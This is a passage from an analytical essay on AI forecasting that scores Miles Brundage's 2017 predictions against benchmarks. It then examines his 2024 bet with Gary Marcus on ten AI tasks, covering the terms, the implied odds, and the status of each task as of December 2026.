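Later results suggest that people who are bullish about AI don't always overestimate a single year's progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best system reached 40.7%. They were too high on a software benchmark (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and much too low on a cybersecurity one (62% forecast, 82% actual). They also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4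 billion.

### Experts, familiar subjects and trends

Brundage attributed his failed forecasts about speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge partly to deferring to a few bullish experts. He suspected that his social circle contributed, since he spent a lot of time with people who worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they thought AI was moving fast. He planned to seek out more sceptics. He also noted that a fashionable subject such as transfer learning can attract researchers because it is difficult and interesting, which doesn't make a breakthrough likely within the year.

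He also noticed that he did better in areas he knew. His five Atari forecasts average .188 and the other six .230, a small difference. Without the two freebies, the remaining four non-Atari forecasts average .343, which supports his lesson better. However, he had said beforehand that he was less sure about Labyrinth, and that forecast came true. He had been considering forecasts about robotics and similar control problems for 2018, but now had doubts because he had read those papers less carefully.

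He seemed most attached to the lesson that his forecasts from quantitative trends had beaten those from expert opinion, gut feeling or the popularity of a field. The simplest grouping supports this. The five forecasts that extended a trend or started from recent scores (three on Atari scores, one on Labyrinth and one on learning speed) average .122, while the other six average .285.

But Montezuma's Revenge arguably belongs with the first five. In 2018 Brundage said he had deferred to experts about it, but in the 2017 post he cited no experts and argued from recent scores, as he did for Labyrinth. Moving it to that group changes the averages to .183 and .245 and closes more than half of the gap. Under the equal-compute standard, the original five forecasts average .322, worse than the other six.

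Brundage's own forecasts are weak evidence that extending trends is a good way to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers better evidence, from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and skilled forecasters made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual ones, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. The choice of questions favored the rule somewhat, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

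Brundage did not blame only himself for the forecasts that were hard to grade. He thought he would have been more likely to write them precisely if the field had agreed on how to evaluate systems.

### Without a base rate

Whether .211 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were, and Brundage said he didn't know. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, so you can see who did well on the hard ones, but nobody else had given probabilities for his whole list. He also lacked a base rate, a record of how predictable AI progress usually is.

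Levermore (2023) provides a rough comparison in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the Rethink Priorities post with the revised StarCraft verdict. In the survey, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing Python code. By Levermore's estimate, they expected about nine to be feasible by early 2023, and ten were. He gave their median forecasts a Brier score of .21.

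That is almost exactly Brundage's score, but the match doesn't mean much. The researchers were forecasting more than five years ahead, and Brundage only one. They also gave dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which Levermore turned into probabilities by rounding down to the nearest of the three. Levermore also had to judge what laboratories could do as well as what they had done. When readers pressed him about high-school essays, he worked out that counting that task as achieved would raise the researchers' score to .24.

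Hoessly warns against comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions, because the scores depend heavily on the underlying probabilities. A partial remedy is to compare each forecaster with someone who knew only the overall success rate and gave it as the answer to every question. That person would answer 64% on Brundage's list and score .231, and would answer 31% on the survey and score .215. Brundage did a little better than this benchmark, and the researchers were about level with theirs. This is a demanding standard, because neither Brundage nor the researchers knew the overall rate in advance.

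The researchers do better on Levermore's other checks. When he made all their dates 1.5 times later or sooner, the score worsened to .27 or .29. When he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, it worsened to .31, which suggests that they had some idea of which tasks would come first. One commenter still thought they had probably been lucky, because a newer survey in 2022 had placed several milestones years away when AI had already reached them or would within months.

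Metaculus offers a closer comparison because its users gave explicit probabilities. Across 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the median of their forecasts scored .207. Pooling many people's forecasts usually makes them more accurate, so Brundage's .211 looks respectable for one person. But some of the Metaculus questions were about funding, laws or company strategy, and may have been easier or harder than his. Luck also had a large effect, even with 64 questions. When Metaculus simulated outcomes as if its users' probabilities were exactly right, the forecasts still scored worse than .207 nearly a quarter of the time.

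In *Robodamus*, Calum Chace graded his own 12 forecasts for 2017, the same year as Brundage's, but less formally. He gave himself five points, which he called "a bit rubbish". He stated no probabilities, so his forecasts can't be given a Brier score. Many were also vague or had several parts, and he awarded half-points for two. The points he explicitly gave add up to four, so the fifth must come from two forecasts, on self-driving cars and internet-connected devices, that he discussed without giving a verdict.

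Brundage scored seven out of 11 and Chace five out of 12, but the scores are hard to compare because the two men were mostly predicting different things. They overlapped on speech recognition. Chace expected machines to match people even in noisy environments and, like Brundage, acknowledged that they hadn't.

The State of AI Report, an annual industry survey, has a longer record of the same kind. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The strict success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. These forecasts have no probabilities either, and their writers often chose bold predictions, such as an AI-generated video game becoming the most watched title on the streaming site Twitch. A person who knew only the strict success rate and gave every prediction a 48% chance would have scored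 .25.

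## The 2024 bet with Gary Marcus on what AI can do by the end of 2027

Brundage ended the 2018 review with "To be continued" and gave that 70% confidence. He set no deadline, so nobody can mark it false, but on 4 June 2026 the review was still the newest post in his blog feed. He has kept making AI predictions elsewhere, mostly without percentages. He hasn't graded them on that blog, though he may have graded some publicly elsewhere. The bet with Marcus, by contrast, has a deadline, odds and outside judges.

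### What Brundage has predicted since leaving OpenAI

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, two months after Brundage left the company. The same day, he wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was "almost certain to be built and deployed in the next few years".

He based this on how existing systems were trained. A language model first learns to predict text from the internet, picking up grammar, facts and some reasoning. It then gets feedback on how well it solves real tasks. Brundage argued that with enough trial and error, AI could outperform people at any well-defined task. He expected companies to do far more of this training, build much bigger data centres and automate more of AI research within a few years at most. He admitted that he had no airtight argument.

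The part about AI research has held up well. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Two claims from 2025 are harder to grade. In the first, Brundage said that 2025 seemed to be the year AI would have capabilities that could cause billions in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review of such claims, marked this one "likely false" for lack of any strong indication that it was true. But Brundage was predicting what AI would be able to do, so a year without a disaster doesn't refute him, and he named no test that would. He also predicted, "very roughly", "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027", the same deadline as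 the bet.

### The terms

Marcus and Brundage announced the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks come from earlier essays by Marcus. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither wanted the result to depend on hardware.

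| | Task | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations (invented facts) | Ordinary adult |
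| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient humans |
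| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | The most proficient humans |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | The most proficient humans |
| 10 | Translate arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | The most proficient humans |

Tasks 7 to 9 allow "little or no human involvement". An amendment to task 3 requires the length and quality of a *New York Times* obituary, which few ordinary adults could write.

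A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide, so the result may not come until well into 2028. They will judge whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline with modest resources, for example $1 million of compute and ten person-weeks of work. AI doesn't need to have actually done the task, which helps Brundage wherever no company has had a reason to try. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is fine.

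The two men later softened task 10, after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. An AI system now has to translate 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers can use only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that take limited further reading to connect to those libraries. The system still has to get all 20 right, so one that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time.

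The loser will donate his stake, $20,000 for Brundage or $2,000 for Marcus, to a charity that the winner chooses. Each man has pledged to donate his stake even if he wins, so in effect the winner decides where all $22,000 goes.

### What the odds imply

Brundage is risking the say over his own $20,000 to gain the say over Marcus's $2,000. If p is the probability that he wins, he breaks even when

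2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. If the ten tasks were equally likely and independent, each would need a probability of about 89% for him to have that chance of getting eight.

The tasks are far from equally likely, though. If AI can do everything on the list except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, the total is seven and Brundage loses. Even if the other seven are certain, he needs a 55% chance on each of those three to reach 91% overall, assuming they are independent. If the other seven have a 95% chance each, he needs about 73% on each of the three.

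Assuming the tasks are independent is also generous to Brundage. A panel that finds AI's books short of Pulitzer standard will probably judge its screenplays similarly, so including both gives him less than two full extra chances.

Commenting on Marcus and Brundage's announcement, one reader told Marcus he had probably got a good deal, because the three prize-level tasks verge on superintelligence. Another thought the books and screenplays could be feasible. The two bettors agreed that AI doing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities.

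The odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and an update to the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Anyone who gave Brundage less than a 91% chance of winning would want Marcus's side of the bet, even if they thought Brundage would probably win.

Outside forecasters thought Brundage had offered Marcus far too generous odds. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,300. The forecasters probably doubted that AI could do the hardest tasks, since related questions on the site gave it a 99% chance of understanding novels and a 90% chance of translating proofs, though by 2030. These odds are almost two years old and predate nearly all the evidence that now matters.

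### Marcus's case

Marcus doubts that making the current kind of system bigger will lead to AGI. Around the end of 2025, he wrote in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that language models were still unreliable, as were agents that carry out tasks on their own, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 hadn't solved hallucinations. He thought many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. He expected more work on other approaches, including neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with classical programming. His first prediction was that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2026 or 2027.

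Marcus had taken the sceptical side of such bets before. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus disputed this, and an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Taylor later marked Musk's prediction "mostly false".

Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. He marked this forecast correct. Taylor agreed, and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but not any four. The outcome was still uncertain in September 2025, when a prediction-market page, *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, listed a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four that year.

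That success is weak evidence about how the bet will turn out at the end of 2027. Marcus was forecasting what a single system would solve, while the judges will consider what tailored systems could do with a budget, and the bet still had two years to run.

His remark about diminishing returns has held up less well. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. It found that superforecasters, people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. Mostly only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

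In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that superhuman AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They meant AI so good that a company would sooner give up all its human researchers than its AI. Such AI would help Brundage a great deal with the bet's science and programming tasks, but it's less clear how much it would improve a screenplay.

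### Where the tasks stand in December 2026

Brundage's 2024 argument was about well-defined tasks, where a system can try something, find out whether it worked and try again, but half of the bet is about tasks where success is partly a matter of taste. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin called the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure it with simulated vending machines and with a real café and shop managed by AI.

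Proof translation is the easiest task on the list to grade, because a program can check whether a formal proof is valid, though someone still has to confirm that it proves the theorem in the paper. Published proofs often skip steps that a specialist would fill in, and the system has to supply them. If the system fails this task, it will probably be because the task requires 20 successes out of 20.

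AI has improved quickly at programming. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In January 2026, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed 24 hours for the end of the year, but by early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach around 350 hours by the end of 2027, or nearly nine working weeks.

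A nine-week time horizon is roughly long enough for a substantial program, but it is for a 50% success rate, and task 6 says "reliably" and "bug-free". Experienced programmers rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug. The $1 million budget helps because it pays for a lot of testing and many fresh attempts. The judges will have to decide whether "bug-free" means that the program passes every reasonable test or that nobody ever finds a fault in it.

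Writing a legal brief or an obituary requires not making things up. Since 2023, lawyers have got into trouble for filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented. Those incidents involved careless use of general chatbots, whereas the judges have to consider a system that someone has spent ten person-weeks adapting. Such a system could look up every case in a legal database before citing it. Invented facts in an obituary are harder to catch because no complete record of a person's life exists, although the terms rule out only "obvious" inventions. The panel decides whether a brief is persuasive or an obituary engaging.

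Novels look easier for AI than films. Taylor's verdict on the reading task was only "perhaps", but that was at the end of 2025. For a film, a system also has to combine pictures, speech and timing to identify when a scene is funny. Both tests need works too new for reviews or summaries of them to be in the system's training data.

The video game task is almost the opposite of what the Atari systems did in 2017. Ape-X needed the equivalent of about 12 years of continuous play for each game. To meet the bet's standard, a system must learn the basics of almost any new game within a few hours at most. Good results on a few famous games would not be enough, particularly if the system had read guides to them.

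Brundage's position is probably weakest on the book and screenplay tasks. In mid-2026, *hurtling through 2026* reviewed a forecast that AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into an excellent visual novel or a ten-hour text adventure as good as the acclaimed *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models agreed that this clearly hadn't happened yet. This standard is one person's and applies to games, not books, but it is less demanding than winning a Pulitzer. A system also can't practise against a Pulitzer jury thousands of times, as it can against a proof checker.

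### Does a mathematical proof count as a Nobel-caliber discovery?

If AI's books and screenplays fall short, Brundage needs AI to complete the Nobel task, and a mathematical proof may be his best chance. A panel can settle whether a proof is correct more easily than whether most scientific claims are. Brundage wrote in December 2024 that o3 made it clear that superhuman mathematics was coming much sooner than many people had expected.

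The judges have broad discretion and could reasonably decide either way on whether a mathematical proof counts. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the task requires "scientific discoveries". But "Nobel-caliber" is a standard of importance, and a proof that settled a famous problem could meet it.

The "paradigm-shifting" requirement is a bigger obstacle, because a proof of something most mathematicians already believe confirms the existing view. One that overturned their expectations would more plausibly qualify.

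In a 2025 remark that Taylor collected, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind said that AGI should be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones, and gave relativity as an example. The terms of the bet don't include this stricter test, but a judge who understood "paradigm-shifting" the same way would want a new theory and not only a proof.

AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also gives the judges an example of what isn't enough. Two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. The announcement came less than three months before the bet, yet Marcus and Brundage still listed Nobel-caliber discovery as something for AI to achieve. They presumably wanted AI to do more of the discovering itself.

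Even if the judges accept a proof, Brundage will need all seven tasks outside the prize-level group, unless a book or screenplay makes up for a failure. If each of the seven had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of getting them all would be only about 70%.
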